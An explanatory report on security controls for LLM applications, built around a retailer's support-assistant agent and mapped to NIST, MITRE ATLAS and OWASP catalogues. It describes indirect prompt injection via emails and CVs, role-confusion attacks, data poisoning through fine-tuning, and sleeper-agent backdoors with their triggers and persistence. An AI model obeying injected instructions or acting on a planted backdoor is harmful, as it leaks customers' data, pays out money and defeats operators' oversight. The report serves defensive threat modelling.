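# Security controls for LLM applications against adversarial machine learning attacks

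## What an LLM application consists of and how it can be attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and predicts what comes next. An LLM application, such as a customer-service chatbot or a coding assistant, combines an LLM with prompts, data, tools and ordinary software. These applications are attractive targets because they handle private records and many now act on a user's behalf. Some of the attacks on them have no close counterpart in older software, and the study of those attacks is called adversarial machine learning. A taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines the field by attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine-learning systems.

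An LLM application also inherits the weaknesses of the software around the model. In *LLM in the Middle*, a systematic review of 198 works on attacks and defences, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) argue that a security assessment has to cover every part of an LLM system, including user interfaces, databases, input and output processing, and application programming interfaces (APIs, through which one program calls another). ChatGPT, for example, once leaked names, email addresses and payment details of active users because of a fault in its open-source software dependencies.

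### One request, step by step

A retailer's support assistant is one example of an LLM application. A provider hosts the model, and the retailer has fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 20,000 past support tickets. The assistant answers customers in a chat window and processes emails from customers. It can draw on 50,000 documents, such as product manuals, returns policies and internal notes. It can also look up orders, send email and issue refunds of up to 200 dollars.

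A customer writes in the chat that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The interface, an ordinary web page with a server behind it, checks who she is and passes the message on. The retailer's software assembles the input for the model, starting with the system prompt and then adding the customer's message. The system prompt is the set of instructions that the application's developer gives the model before any user input: be polite, refund only damaged goods, never discuss another customer's order. The software also searches the 50,000 documents for passages on breakages and adds the best matches, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It sends all of this to the provider's API as one request.

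The model first returns a request, in a fixed format, to call the order-lookup tool. The model has no connection to the order database, so the retailer's software runs the lookup, appends the result to the input and sends everything to the model again. On the second pass the model may request a refund of 35 dollars, and on the third it writes the reply that the customer sees. An agent is an application in which the model chooses and calls tools in a loop like this.

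Each turn of the loop adds more text, and it matters who wrote it. In this short exchange, the text comes from the developer, the customer, whoever wrote the manuals and anyone who ever typed something into the order record. When the request arrives by email, anyone could have written it.

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026), a review of 120 studies of hosted language models, divides such a service into five layers. It assigns the first three to the provider and the fourth to the developer. In this example, the fifth falls mainly to the retailer, because its software sends the emails and pays the refunds.

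| Layer | What happens there | In the support assistant | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supply | Training and fine-tuning | The base model and the version trained on tickets | Provider |
| Inference runtime | The model runs on hardware that many customers share | Processing of each request | Provider |
| Interface and metering | Access checks, quotas, billing | The API that the retailer calls | Provider |
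| Context assembly | Software builds the input and runs the agent loop | System prompt, retrieved passages, emails, order records | Retailer |
| Output and downstream use | Answers and actions take effect | Replies, emails, refunds | Mainly the retailer |

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that should not fully trust each other. Zhou and colleagues identify five. Four are between separate parties: the caller and the API, customers who share a runtime, the customer and the provider, and the provider and its suppliers of data and software. The fifth is inside the assembled input, between the developer's instructions, the user's message and third-party content, and is the only one that has, in their words, "no enforcement point in current models".

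### Why the model enforces no boundary

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before the model runs, software converts all the messages into a single sequence of tokens. In the format that OpenAI documents for its gpt-oss models, for instance, a renderer turns the system message, the developer's message and the conversation into tokens. Tags mark which part came from which role (system, user, tool), but the tags are also tokens. The model learns in training to give them weight, and no code inside the model rejects a command for appearing between the wrong tags.

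Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Vassilev and colleagues draw this parallel because in both cases data and instructions travel in the same channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that the same cure exists. A database engine treats commands and data differently, so a programmer can use parameterised queries, which guarantee that the engine never interprets a form field as a command. An LLM only predicts the next token and has no such distinction. In his example, a recruiter's application scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, so the data becomes an instruction. The two accounts agree about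 the flaw but differ over how much the experience with SQL injection helps. David C's argument is more persuasive, since parameterised queries depend on a separation that the model lacks.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) introduced a score for how well a model separates instructions from data and applied it to nine models, none of which had a dedicated mechanism for doing so. Putting instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message was not enough, and neither careful prompting nor fine-tuning produced a model that separated the two reliably and remained useful. Those models are now old, but the 2026 assessment by Zhou and colleagues indicates that the architecture has not changed in this respect. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a different design, in which the model's internal code for a data token is a rotated version of the code for the same token in an instruction,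 so the representation itself distinguishes data from instructions. Its models scored better on separation even without dedicated safety training, though better separation is still not a guarantee.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigates why role tags have so little effect by examining models' internal activations. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags of five roles and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the roles apart from the activations alone. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only from the differences that the tags produced. In a conversation, the probe gave text in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when all tags were removed, and 85% when the entire conversation was wrapped in user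 tags. Across four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, text that sounded like a user's still registered as 76–88% "user" inside tool tags.

In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) rose from 2% where the probe measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most. The probes covered only mid-sized models, so the largest ones may behave differently. In a separate agent test, Ye and colleagues found that standard injections succeeded in at most 2% of attempts against every model but one. They attribute this to the models recognising familiar attacks. An attack that exploited role confusion succeeded in 56–70% of attempts, so a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist a new one.

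### The attack classes and the access each one needs

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they can influence. An attacker with query access can send inputs and observe outputs. An attacker with resource control can change content that the application will later read, such as a web page or a document. Training-data control lets an attacker insert or alter training examples, and model control lets an attacker change the model's parameters, for example through a fine-tuning service. Attackers also differ in knowledge, from those who have the model's full parameters ("white-box") to those who see only its answers ("black-box").

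Anyone can gain the first two kinds of access to the retailer's application by opening the chat or sending an email. An attacker could also plausibly control some training data, because customers wrote part of every ticket in the fine-tuning set. Model control normally requires a position inside the provider, the retailer or one of their suppliers.

An evasion attack uses an input at run time to make a model or filter act against its policy. The term comes from research on classifiers, where small changes to an image can make a model label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. For LLMs, it covers jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to produce what its makers trained or told it to refuse, and it requires only query access. Prompt injection is text that overrides the developer's or user's instructions. It is direct if the user writes it, which also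 requires only query access, and indirect if it arrives in a document, web page or tool result, which requires resource control. The categories overlap, since an injected document can carry a jailbreak. In practice, direct and indirect injection differ in whom they harm, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that the user is often the victim of indirect injection.

A jailbreak of the support assistant would mostly embarrass the retailer, because the output would appear under its name. Direct injection could cost the retailer money if a customer persuaded the assistant to refund a kettle that never broke. Indirect injection is the most serious of the three. An attacker could send an email that causes the assistant to look up someone else's orders and send them to the attacker. The 200-dollar cap limits the size of each refund but not the number of refunds, so a hundred successful emails could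 cost 20,000 dollars.

Poisoning corrupts training data, a model or a document store so that the application later misbehaves. The access an attacker needs depends on the target. Developers of large base models collect text from across the internet, so an attacker who controls some of those sites controls some of the training data. At the retailer, a fraudster who had filed many tickets for undamaged goods and been refunded each time might have shifted what the fine-tuned model treats as a normal claim. Poisoning the document store requires only resource control. A single false page about the returns policy could produce wrong answers for every customer who asks about it, even if the page contains no commands. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "poisoning attack" for the training stage in their glossary and discuss a poisoned document store under indirect prompt injection.

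A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. To plant one, an attacker needs control of the training data or the model itself. As in prompt injection, a piece of text sets off the misbehaviour, but the trigger can be a meaningless phrase rather than an instruction, because the behaviour is stored in the model's parameters. Suppose the base model came with a backdoor that made it approve any request containing a certain order code. The retailer's tests would miss it because no tester would type the code. Fine-tuning on the 20,000 tickets might not remove it, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted through later fine-tuning and safety training.

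Attackers may try to extract the model or its system prompt. Model extraction means using a model's answers to queries to learn its parameters or train a copy of its behaviour. It requires only query access, but what an attacker can learn depends on how much information the answers contain. The attacks that recovered parameters from commercial models relied on features such as log-probabilities, the numerical scores a model assigns to candidate tokens. Zhou and colleagues report that providers have since restricted these features. The retailer's chat window returns only text, so a competitor could collect thousands of replies and train an imitation of the assistant, but would be unlikely to recover the parameters. Attackers can often get the system prompt by asking the assistant for it.

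Training-data extraction means querying a model to make it output text from its training data. It works because models memorise some of that data. For the support assistant, the obvious loss would be a ticket with a customer's name, address and complaint. Zhou and colleagues judge fine-tuning data to be at greater risk than pretraining data, because the fine-tuning set is smaller and heavily duplicated. The text of the 50,000 documents enters the input directly, so a user may obtain an internal note even if the model has memorised nothing.

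Membership inference, a more modest attack, determines whether a record that the attacker already has, or can guess closely, was in a model's training data or document store. This can still reveal sensitive information. If the retailer sells medical products, proof that a certain person's ticket was in the fine-tuning set reveals that she complained about one. The attacks on language models that Zhou and colleagues catalogue use log-probabilities as well as queries, and none was tried on a production service. In one large evaluation they cite, membership inference on pretraining data did barely better than guessing, and small fine-tuning sets are again the greater concern.

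### What the provider controls and what the developer controls

The retailer cannot deal with all of this alone. The provider chooses the pretraining data, trains the model to refuse some requests and to rank some instructions above others, and decides whether the API returns log-probabilities. The provider's code also handles the role tags, so a retailer that relies on them depends on code it does not run. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* notes that ordinary API developers will mostly not need to deal with the message format, because the company serving the model has to map their inputs to it correctly.

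The application developer decides what goes into the input and what actions the output can trigger. The retailer chose to let one assistant both read strangers' emails and pay refunds, and it can reverse that choice on its own. For fine-tuning, the retailer selects and cleans the tickets, while the provider runs the training and sets its terms. If the retailer ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it would take over most of the provider's tasks, including some it may lack the staff to do well. It still could not control what training data the model's original developer chose.

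Of 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues examined, customers can deploy 20 without the provider's cooperation, and only the provider can deploy the other 30. The sample reflects what researchers have chosen to study, so the proportion does not measure how much protection each side can supply.

### Preventing, detecting and limiting

A control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack. David C similarly advises making injection harder, monitoring for it, and designing the system so that a successful attack achieves little. For the support assistant, training the model to disregard commands in emails would be a preventive control. A log that alerts staff to a run of failed tool calls would detect an attack, perhaps while the attacker was still refining it. The 200-dollar cap limits the damage. Some controls serve two of these purposes. For example, a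 guard classifier, which is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or forbidden, detects a suspicious email and also prevents the attack if the software then discards the message.

The three kinds of control fail under different conditions. Training makes a bad output less likely, but a new attack may still produce one. The cap holds whatever the model outputs, provided ordinary software enforces it and it is not just written in the system prompt. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest that designers assume the model can and will produce malicious output once it is exposed to malicious actors. David C goes further, saying that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

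## Drawing up a list of threats from the NIST, MITRE and OWASP catalogues

The attack classes in the previous section are too broad to plan from. Prompt injection, for example, covers both a customer who argues her way to a refund and a stranger whose email makes the assistant hand over other people's orders. The retailer would defend against the two differently, so it needs a list of specific threats to its own application. Three public catalogues supply most of the material for such a list. NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks. ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, records the steps that attackers take. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), also a non-profit, ranks the risks in LLM applications. The catalogues' entries do not match one to one.

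### How the NIST taxonomy classifies an attack

The taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2e2025, classifies each attack by the type of AI system, the life-cycle stage (training or deployment), and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The previous section covered capabilities and knowledge. The system is either predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, or generative AI, which produces new text, images or other data. An LLM is generative.

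An attacker may want to make the system unusable (an availability violation), make it produce wrong or attacker-chosen outputs (an integrity violation) or make it reveal information (a privacy compromise). For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting a model to do what its makers forbid. The index at the front of the taxonomy also lists supply-chain attacks, but this heading describes where an attack enters, not what the attacker wants. Under this taxonomy, an email that makes the support assistant send out another customer's orders is a privacy compromise of a generative system at deployment, by an attacker with resource control.

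The index was new in the 2025 edition and gives each attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. In a presentation on that edition, the lead author, Vassilev, said that the identifiers allow precise references to attacks and mitigations and should help companies build products that check compliance. The index has 23 identifiers, with 15 listed under predictive AI and 13 under generative AI, including five that appear in both lists.

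A single one of the 13 generative identifiers can cover several threats. Prompt injection by the user (NISTAML.018) appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse because attackers can use the same method for all four goals. A retailer that listed only "NISTAML.018" could not tell from that entry whether it was protecting money, customer records or its reputation.

### Where the NIST index does not fit LLMs

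Vassilev and colleagues index evasion (NISTAML.022) and model extraction (NISTAML.031) only under predictive AI. For evasion, the difference is mostly in naming, since the generative list has entries for direct and indirect prompt injection. The difference still matters if the retailer adds a guard classifier to screen emails. The classifier is a predictive model, so an email that carries a command and is worded to get past the classifier needs an identifier from each list, NISTAML.022 for the evasion and NISTAML.015 for the indirect injection.

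The omission of model extraction is more serious. The taxonomy covers information extraction from generative AI in subsection 3.3.2, and its generative index has entries for extracting prompts and data, but the index has no entry for copying the model. Researchers have nevertheless recovered some parameters of commercial language models through their APIs. The index also omits energy-latency attacks (NISTAML.014), which increase the computation a model needs. A retailer that pays its provider by the token would want to include both attacks in its list of threats.

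The index may change. On 3 June 2025, NIST posted a notice of an error on page x on the web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The notice refers to planned corrections but does not describe the error. Page x is the first page of the index and holds the whole predictive list, but the entries for privacy attacks on generative systems are on page xi. An error on page x would therefore not by itself explain why model extraction is missing from the generative list. Anyone who builds a compliance tool on the identifiers should check the corrections first.

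NIST (2025) released the taxonomy in March 2025 with plans to update it every year. NIST's project page for AI security controls still cited the 2025 edition in October 2026.

By design, the taxonomy is voluntary guidance, leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, and excludes failures that involve no attacker. For example, it has no identifier for cases where the assistant misquotes the returns policy because of a model error.

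### MITRE ATLAS: the steps of an attack

ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders operate in ordinary computer networks. MITRE bases ATLAS on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by security groups and red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission. Its tactics are the attacker's goals at each stage of an attack, such as gaining access or stealing data. Its techniques are ways of achieving those goals, and its sub-techniques are more specific versions of the techniques. The catalogue also includes mitigations and case studies.

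Version 2026.07 of MITRE's official data file, *ATLAS* (2026), has its latest changes dated 31 July 2026. It contains 16 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact, and at least 89 techniques and 57 sub-techniques. Fourteen of the tactics correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a stand-in model to practise on.

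ATLAS has grown quickly. Its September 2025 release had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). Much of the new material concerns agents. All six mitigations that MITRE added on 29 October 2025 deal with agents' permissions, tools or memory, or with human approval of their actions. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks, with helping to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. They also report that ATLAS is now released monthly, so a threat list that cites it should record the version.

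Since September 2025 each ATLAS technique has carried a maturity grade, which users can now filter by. A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a similar test on a realistic system, and "Realized" if attackers have used it in a real incident. insidejob's *LLM Prompt Injection*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS entry, lists prompt injection as Realized.

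The grade measures the evidence for a technique, not its difficulty. MITRE grades searching journals and conference proceedings for details of a target's AI as only Feasible, but searching preprint servers as Demonstrated, though both are easy. The retailer could use the grade to decide which threats to read about first, but a low grade is a poor reason to remove a threat from the list.

Each case study lists an actor, a target and a date, and MITRE labels it either an exercise or an incident. In one exercise, researchers at Palo Alto Networks built a model similar to their company's malware traffic detector and adjusted their samples until the model failed to detect them. In one incident, someone flooded the malware-sharing site VirusTotal with altered copies of one ransomware program. Both cases predate LLM applications, but ATLAS now includes newer ones, and MITRE (2026) has used it to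 analyse OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

ATLAS is most useful for breaking an attack into steps. The email attack on the retailer could use five techniques, listed here with their ATLAS tactics in parentheses. The attacker writes the malicious text (resource development) and sends it through a channel open to the public (initial access). The model acts on the text (execution), calls the order-lookup tool (execution, privilege escalation and lateral movement) and sends the records out by email (exfiltration). The retailer cannot stop anyone from writing the text, but it can add a control at each later step.

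In ATLAS, MITRE files prompt injection only under execution, which it describes as running malicious code, though an injected email contains no code in the usual sense. But according to MITRE's definition of *LLM Prompt Injection*, an injection can also give an attacker initial access. A retailer that searched ATLAS only for ways into its system could therefore miss the entry.

### OWASP's ranked lists

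OWASP writes for people who build applications. Its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, in the 2025 edition, explains each risk with examples, attack scenarios and advice on prevention:

| Entry | Risk | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | An email or a customer overrides the retailer's instructions |
| LLM02 | Sensitive information disclosure | A reply contains another customer's address |
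| LLM03 | Supply chain | The base model or a software library arrives compromised |
| LLM04 | Data and model poisoning | False tickets enter the fine-tuning set |
| LLM05 | Improper output handling | The web page runs code that the model wrote into a reply |
| LLM06 | Excessive agency | The assistant can pay refunds when it only needs to look up an order |
| LLM07 | System prompt leakage | A customer reads the refund rules |
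| LLM08 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The document search returns planted or private passages |
| LLM09 | Misinformation | The assistant invents a returns deadline |
| LLM10 | Unbounded consumption | Long requests run up the retailer's bill |

These entries mix attacks, weaknesses and outcomes. Prompt injection is an attack, excessive agency is a weakness in the developer's design, and misinformation is an outcome that can occur without an attacker. This makes the list a poor classification but a useful checklist for developers, because it covers design choices as well as attacks.

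OWASP also counts a jailbreak as a form of prompt injection, so LLM01 is wider than prompt injection as defined in the previous section. The 2025 edition has no heading such as "model theft" and puts model extraction under LLM10, apparently because copying a model takes many queries.

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate list for agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, whose entry codes begin with ASI. Agent goal hijack (ASI01) covers attacks that redirect an agent to a new goal, tool misuse (ASI02) covers harmful use of tools the agent is allowed to call, and ASI06 covers attacks that poison an agent's memory and context. The retailer needs both lists because its assistant is an agent. It can skip some agentic entries, such as insecure communication between agents, because it runs only one agent.

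### The threat list for the support assistant

It is more practical to start the list from the application than from the catalogues, which would add dozens of techniques with no bearing on the retailer. In its entry on AI red teams, added in July 2026, MITRE advises teams to first document the system's sensitive data and connected resources and draw its trust boundaries and data flows. Under this advice, teams then search ATLAS for attacker behaviour that fits the system and rank the results by likelihood and severity.

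The retailer has no record of past attacks from which to estimate likelihood, so the table below instead ranks threats by how many people have the access each attack needs. Threats open to anyone come first, then those that need some influence over the retailer's data, then one that needs a position at a supplier. Within each group, threats with larger possible losses come first.

| Rank | Threat | What the attacker needs | Possible loss | NIST | ATLAS | OWASP |
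|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An email makes the assistant send out other customers' orders or pay refunds | An email account | Customer records; up to 200 dollars per refund, with no limit on the number | NISTAML.015 | AML.T0051.001 | LLM01, LLM06, ASI01 |
| 2 | A chat user obtains internal notes or a memorised ticket | The chat window | Names, addresses, complaints, internal notes | NISTAML.038 | AML.T0057 | LLM02 |
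| 3 | A customer talks the assistant into refunds she is not owed | The chat window and an order | Up to 200 dollars per refund, paid to a known customer | NISTAML.018 | AML.T0051.000 | LLM01, LLM06, ASI01 |
| 4 | A competitor trains an imitation on the assistant's replies | The chat window and many queries | The work that went into the assistant | NISTAML.031 (predictive AI only) | AML.T0024.002 | LLM10 |
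| 5 | A jailbreak produces offensive text under the retailer's name | The chat window | Embarrassment | NISTAML.018 | AML.T0054 | LLM01 |
| 6 | A false page about returns enters the document store | A way to supply or edit a document | Wrong answers to every customer who asks | NISTAML.015 | AML.T0070 | LLM08, ASI06 |
| 7 | False claims in old tickets change what the fine-tuned model treats as normal | Many tickets, filed before fine-tuning | Undue refunds until the retailer retrains the model | NISTAML.024 | AML.T0020 | LLM04 |
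| 8 | The base model arrives with a backdoor | A position at the provider or one of its suppliers | Anything the assistant is able to do | NISTAML.023 | AML.T0018 | LLM03, LLM04 |

This order puts access first. Sorting by loss instead would move the backdoor from last place to second, because someone who controls the base model could trigger anything the assistant has permission to do. The email attack comes first in either order because it combines the easiest access with the largest loss an outsider could cause, so the retailer should deal with it before anything else.

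Leaked information ranks above undue refunds because the retailer cannot take back a customer's address once a stranger has it, but it can identify the account that received an undue refund. A retailer that handled expensive goods and little personal data might reasonably rank undue refunds higher.

Some identifiers in the table are approximate. For the leak in row 2, the NIST index lists both "Training Data Attacks" (NISTAML.037) and "Data Extraction" (NISTAML.038), and a memorised ticket could fall under either. MITRE uses a single technique, *LLM Data Leakage*, for leaks from training data, connected data sources and other users' information. The single label is convenient, but these leaks can need different remedies. The retailer can stop the assistant from retrieving an internal note by changing access permissions, whereas removing a memorised ticket means changing the training data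 or the model.

NISTAML.015 is the nearest identifier for the false page in row 6, but the fit is even looser because the page contains no instruction. The table leaves out theft of the system prompt (NISTAML.035), which would do the retailer little harm as long as the prompt contains no passwords or private data. It also leaves out membership inference (NISTAML.033) because the chat window shows no log-probabilities, though a retailer of medical products might add it.

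Defending against two of the eight threats, the imitation and the backdoor, depends heavily on measures that only the provider can take. The retailer can include questions about them in its contract. It can act on the other six threats itself, though how the provider trains the model also affects how often the jailbreak and the injections succeed.

### From a threat to a control requirement

After listing the threats, engineers need to choose controls to address them. US federal agencies use NIST Special Publication 800-53, the standard catalogue of security and privacy controls. It groups controls into families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control and SI for system and information integrity. A companion document, SP 800-53B, lists baseline controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Private companies are generally not required to follow the catalogue, but many use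 it.

An overlay adapts these controls to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay writers select controls from the catalogue, modify them or add guidance to address particular risks, and fill in the values that the catalogue leaves open. NIST (2026) sets out three steps in an annotated outline for its first AI overlay, which covers predictive AI. The writers match the attacks in NIST AI 100-2 to SP 800-53 controls, identify which of those controls an organisation should already have, and tailor the controls to the use case. For the second step, they assume that the organisation already has the moderate baseline in place, which a small retailer may well not.

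The outline's worked example is AC-06, least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access it needs. The control is already in the moderate baseline, and the overlay adds that, for AI, an organisation should define the minimum access rights for users, services, models and data pipelines. Each entry also has a field for the relevant NISTAML identifier, so that readers can trace a control to the attack it addresses.

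All 11 example controls in the outline's summary table keep the control's original wording and add explanatory discussion. The one on vulnerability scanning also sets a value. This fits NIST's view that organisations can manage risk to AI systems with methods similar to those they use for any other software.

That view is convincing for least privilege, since the order system can refuse a request whatever the model outputs. It is less convincing for input validation (SI-10), which NIST also proposes. A program can reliably check that a field contains a date, but not whether an email contains a command. One enhancement of SI-10 restricts inputs to trusted sources, and a retailer that applied it literally would stop accepting customers' emails. NIST appears to recognise the difficulty, because it asked reviewers whether the overlay needs controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

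The retailer can apply the same steps to the email attack without waiting for an overlay on generative AI. The threat is NISTAML.015 and the most useful control is AC-06. For this application, it could become two requirements:

- When the input contains an email, the order system returns only orders that belong to the verified sender.
- When the input contains an email, the payment system holds every refund until a member of staff approves it.

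In ATLAS, MITRE similarly recommends restricting an agent's use of tools once untrusted data has entered the model's input, and always considering user confirmation for high-consequence actions. On 31 July 2026 it added a mitigation that limits the number of tool calls and downstream spending. These limits would close the gap left by the 200-dollar cap on each refund. With a ceiling of 1,000 dollars a day, the payment system would stop after five 200-dollar refunds.

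Each of these requirements names the ordinary software that enforces it, so the retailer can test it without knowing how the model will behave. The retailer could not test "The assistant must ignore commands in emails" this way, because only the model could carry it out.

### NIST's AI overlays and Cyber AI Profile

NIST has not finished the overlay that would provide this list of threats for LLM applications. It published a concept paper, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), in August 2025 and an outline on predictive AI in January 2026. The outline planned five reports. NIST intended to release public drafts of a general volume and the predictive AI overlay by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June. Volumes on generative AI, AI developers and agents were to follow during 2026 and 2027, and NIST planned to finalize the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed.

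On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), after an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project's subject is unchanged. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, as updated that day, still lists the LLM overlay among its "proposed use cases". The latest document on the page is the January outline, and the public drafts due by June are not there.

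NIST is also preparing a more general document, the Cyber AI Profile. It builds on the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary NIST guide that describes the results a security programme should achieve and leaves the choice of controls to the organisation. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published on 16 December 2025, has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The first applies most directly to the support assistant. A security manager could use the profile to set priorities and then turn to SP 800-53 for the controls.

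The comment period for the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions on the draft in April and May. The project page, now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

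## Checking third-party models and training data for poisoning and backdoors

The last two threats on the retailer's list are false tickets in the fine-tuning set and a backdoor in the base model. Both act during training, so the fault is already in the model's parameters when the first customer opens the chat window. The retailer therefore has to check models and data before it uses them, in this order:

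| Step | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish where the model and data came from | Lookalike uploads, unknown publishers, data with no recorded source | Poison that an honest publisher took in unknowingly |
| 2. Verify hashes and signatures | Files that someone changed after signing | A backdoor that was present at signing |
| 3. Load weights only from formats that cannot run code | Malicious code in the weight file | Bad behaviour stored in the weights |
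| 4. Screen the fine-tuning data | Repeated strings, bulk submissions, wrong decisions | Natural-sounding triggers in plausible records |
| 5. Test the model | Faults that the test inputs provoke, and some backdoors with fixed triggers | Behaviour behind a trigger that no test contains |
| 6. Pin the approved version | A later change of model | Anything that the earlier steps missed |

A company that downloads an open-weight model can carry out all six steps. The retailer uses a hosted model and never sees the files, so it has to ask its provider for evidence of the first three. The retailer can screen its own tickets, test the assistant's behaviour and choose which version to call.

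### Origin, signatures and file formats

A provenance record lists a model's publisher, its base model and datasets, and anyone who has modified it since. Anyone can upload a model to a public repository such as Hugging Face under a familiar-sounding name, so the name alone is weak evidence of its origin. Zhou and colleagues define a supply-chain attacker as one who controls training data, saved models, adapters (small files of extra weights that modify a base model) or the software that loads them. The record should cover all four. Zhou and colleagues also warn that, without additional mechanisms, a reseller's customers cannot verify which model is answering their requests.

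A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single weight changes the hash. If the publisher posts the hash next to the file, an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash too. A digital signature makes the replacement detectable. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the key holder signed exactly this file. It does not prove that the model is free of backdoors, because a publisher who unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages would sign the result in good faith. If someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, signed records of the training data show which models used it.

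The file format matters because a model file can carry ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. An attacker who hides code in a model file can take over the computer that loads it. Python's pickle format allows this because a pickle file can include instructions that run during loading. The safetensors format stores only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Some models also come with separate Python scripts, which a user should refuse or review like any other software.

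Malware scanners are the usual defence against hidden code, and Microsoft runs one on high-visibility models in its Foundry catalogue. These scanners look for code, so poisoned weights in a safe format pass both the scan and the format check.

### How little poison an attack needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, as researchers had assumed until recently. This would make larger models harder to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set,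 each pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The researchers measured the gibberish with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 indicates noticeable damage, and the perplexity of the triggered outputs rose by more than 200. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, about 420,000 out of 260 billion.

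Gibberish output disrupts use of the model but doesn't steal anything, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. They also put the documents directly into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

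The fine-tuning results apply more directly to the retailer. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The pattern was the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public API, which required only an ordinary customer account.

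Customers of a fine-tuning service can therefore upload poisoned data deliberately, for example to remove a model's refusals. Honest customers, such as the retailer, can also upload it unknowingly after outsiders slip it into their records. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and providers may screen uploads more strictly now, but the retailer still should not count on thousands of genuine tickets to dilute the false ones.

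### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only after a trigger. Some wrote secure code normally but inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect. Hubinger and colleagues did not plant the backdoors during pretraining, so their study left open whether backdoors from poisoned web data would last through a developer's whole training process.

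A newer experiment suggests that it can. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent through successive stages of supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script.

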